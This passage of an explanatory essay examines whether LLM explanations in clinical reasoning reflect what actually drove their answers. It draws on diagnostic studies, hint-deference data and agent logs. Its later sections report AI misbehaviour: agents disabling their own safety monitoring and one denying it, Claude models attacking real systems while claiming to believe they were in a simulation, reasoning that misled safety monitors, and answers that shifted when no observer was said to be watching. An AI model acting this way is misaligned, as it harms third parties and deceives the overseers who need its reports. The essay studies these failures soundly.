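Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list at the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. The model therefore had a large lead in written reasoning but no clear lead in listing these diagnoses, which is the part that matters most to a patient. However, there were only 18 usable cases, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

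*Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a smaller study, found a much narrower gap. Ten residents had a median R-IDEA score of 7.0 on ten cases, compared with 7.5 for ordinary GPT-4 and 8.5 for a version with extra training. Only the version with extra training scored significantly higher than the residents.

There is better evidence that these models diagnose well. Brodeur and colleagues took 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department and compared the diagnoses of a later model, o1, with those of two attending physicians. Using the information available when the patient arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. The physicians who scored the lists didn't know who had written them and mostly said they couldn't tell. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated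 in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, described it as a validation of the models' diagnostic performance. That is a fair description, but it doesn't address whether the written reasoning produced the diagnoses.

### What the trainee scales take for granted

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reviews R-IDEA and other instruments from medical education. Its main criticism is that they generally treat what people write or say as a meaningful account of their reasoning. Some instruments also give credit for describing one's own uncertainty or change of mind, which the review notes works only if the speaker is sincere.

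The assumption was already doubtful for doctors, as the Plymouth general practitioners showed, though a doctor's justifications and decisions at least tend to come from the same training. With a language model, a perfect R-IDEA score shows only that the model can write an excellent justification. The review therefore limits itself to "expressed" reasoning and recommends that researchers test faithfulness separately, by changing something and observing the output.

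The review's summary reports that it identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues. This count covers only causal ablation, the removal test used in that study, so it does not mean that there is only one study of faithfulness in medicine. A single reviewer screened the sources, kept no complete search log and did not try to be exhaustive.

Even the narrower count looks too low. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar removal test, and Matton and colleagues had already published one in 2025. The tests that used planted hints or altered patient cases add several more.

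### Answers that change under questioning

In all of these examinations, nobody disagrees with the model. In an interview, however, a question like "why did you skip the D-dimer?" can sound like criticism even when the examiner is only curious. If the model then changes its recommendation, it may have noticed a mistake, or it may just be deferring to the examiner.

To tell which is more likely, one needs to know how often questioning makes a model abandon a right answer as well as how often it makes the model correct a wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, d the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

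accuracy afterwards = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and, when challenged, abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Although it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it abandons right ones, it loses 16 right answers and gains only 8, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. An examiner should worry more when a model that was more accurate to begin with changes its answers under challenge, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

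The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both rates when somebody tells the model what the answer is. The figures below are minimums, calculated from the accuracy they report with and without hints on 100 questions:

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong hint | Wrong answers corrected after a right hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65 of 91 (71%) | 9 of 9 |
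| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69 of 89 (78%) | 11 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 of 87 (85%) | 12 of 13 |

These models mostly chose the answer the hint suggested. An examiner who reveals a preferred answer would therefore learn very little from the model's agreement. However, the hint came with the question, before the models had answered. A challenge afterwards might have less effect, since the model's own answer and reasoning would already be in the conversation. Asking "Are you sure?" also applies much less pressure than naming an option.

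VivaBench gives some idea of how well models change their answers in response to new facts. After receiving test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped about three of its provisional diagnoses per case, kept fewer than one and added two, and the accuracy of its final diagnoses was 18 percentage points higher. Grok 3 Mini Beta kept nearly three and improved by only 5 points. Chiu and colleagues also found that models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not these were right. An examiner therefore has little reason to believe an answer just because the model sticks to it under questioning and sounds more confident each time.

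An examiner can reduce the problem by asking every question in the same neutral words, whether the decision looks right or wrong. Getting the full explanation before voicing any doubt also helps. In the image-and-text tests in *Talked Out of the Truth*, models that adopted a user's wrong answer nearly always adopted it in their reasoning too. An explanation given after the model has changed its answer may therefore be a defence of the examiner's view.

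### How physicians and lay people rate the answers

Examiners also have to judge what they hear. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and had the same three models answer them. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which:

| Rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
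| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, but thought all three were about equally logical. Evidently, an answer can be logical and still be incomplete or wrong. The lay people trusted all three models about equally. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians had rated those answers the least accurate and least complete.

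Trust also did not reliably follow accuracy from one question to the next. The correlation between the lay people's trust and the physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini, but only 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the lay people's trust correlated at 0.50 with how logical the physicians found the answer, which suggests that people trust a well-constructed answer whether or not it is right.

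However, each of these correlations is based on only 30 questions, and each group's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, so even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.5.

The study can't show whether listeners can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Its abstract mentions physicians' assessments of "explanation faithfulness", but the physicians scored accuracy, logic, completeness, urgency and harm. The models were told to be concise and leave out unnecessary detail, so some answers may have contained little explanation to judge. Nobody had established which explanations were faithful, so the ratings couldn't be checked against a correct answer.

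A proper test would use explanations of decisions whose causes the researchers already know. Suppose a model recommends a scan for the suspected clot in two runs, once because of the Wells score and once only because a senior colleague wanted it. If both explanations cite a score of 6, a listener who sees nothing else can't tell which is faithful. Even a medical expert couldn't, because expertise helps a listener spot bad reasons, and an unfaithful explanation can be made up entirely of good reasons.

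### An agent's log as its chart

The examiner in a chart-stimulated recall interview has the chart as well as the doctor's word. For an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, the nearest equivalent to the chart is the log, a record of each action and its result.

A log is in one respect a better record than a chart, because software normally records an agent's actions as they happen, whereas doctors write their own charts and leave a great deal out. Suppose a hospital's agent orders the scan and later explains that it had first checked the patient's earlier test results. If the log shows that it never opened them, the explanation is false. But if the log shows that the agent opened the colleague's note, that doesn't show that the note affected its decision, just as the fact that the Plymouth doctors looked at the family history doesn't show that it affected theirs.

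A log is also useful only if somebody finds and understands the relevant part. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident, from January. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review.

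At OpenAI, staff saw the evidence but didn't grasp its importance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light the following month.

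Records are especially valuable when neither the agent nor its developer controls them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused wiki for software developers. They rebuilt some deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

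### An agent that denied what it had done

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so.

The denial is the simplest kind of statement to check, because it concerns an action and not a reason. Even so, an examiner needs evidence of the action from outside the agent's own account to show that the denial is false. With only the interview, the examiner would have had a clear but wrong answer.

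The denial itself is harder to interpret. Most people would suspect a lie if a doctor denied switching off an alarm an hour earlier, but a model's denial could have several causes. The record of the action might no longer have been in the text the model was working from, or the model might have produced a denial because that is what usually follows such a question. It might also have represented the action and reported otherwise. The log can show that the agent acted, but not which of these explanations is correct. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the reason for the agents' behaviour is still unknown.

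### How Anthropic revised its account

Anthropic's incidents are more informative, because the company first accepted its models' stated reason and then tested it. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July after a review of transcripts. It treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because it concluded that the models had believed their targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models kept writing this in their reasoning traces. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

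The later assessment drew on several kinds of evidence. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, they showed the following:

| Evidence | What it showed |
| --- | --- |
| Log of actions | The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it |
| Reasoning trace | The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Re-runs with edited evidence | Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, until the signs were unambiguous |
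| Separate copies of the model, shown single results without the history | They were much likelier to read the results as coming from a real system |
| Follow-up questions | The model sometimes admitted that its actions might have real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent |
| Internal states | There were weak signs that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |

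The log showed what happened, and the trace contained the model's stated reason. The re-runs tested whether that reason helped drive the model's behavior, much as the altered versions of the clot case had done. If the model was attacking only because it thought nothing was real, evidence that the systems were real should have made it more cautious. Mostly it didn't, although the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm.

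This doesn't quite prove that the stated belief was irrelevant. The model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, so the belief may have worked like the Wells score, where removing one finding doesn't change the plan. A model firmly convinced that it was in a simulation would also have ignored moderate evidence against it. But Anthropic found places in the trace where the model responded to signs that the situation was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Together with the readings by the separate copies, this makes it more likely that the model was interpreting the evidence to suit the task.

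In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was permitted. When Anthropic re-ran the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the assumption in its trace does seem to have been a driving factor.

The third model, an internal research model, stopped on its own once it recognised that the systems were real. In most of the re-runs, however, it carried on, so the log and trace alone would have wrongly suggested that it could be relied on to stop. A single real case can also be falsely reassuring, and a doctor's interviewer, who cannot re-run the case, could not discover this.

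These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had also studied the fourth incident in much less depth. But the revised account is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company than the first one.

The assessment also covers Anthropic's tests of automatic monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was being done. The July account contains the same mistake, for the same reason.

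Questioning the models after the event produced mixed results. When asked, the internal research model usefully acknowledged its biased reasoning, but Mythos 5 did not. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A doctor might be franker in private too, but an examiner can't ask the same doctor the same question in front of two different audiences without the doctor remembering the first conversation. An examiner can easily do this with a model, and if the two answers differ, at least one of them depended on who was listening.
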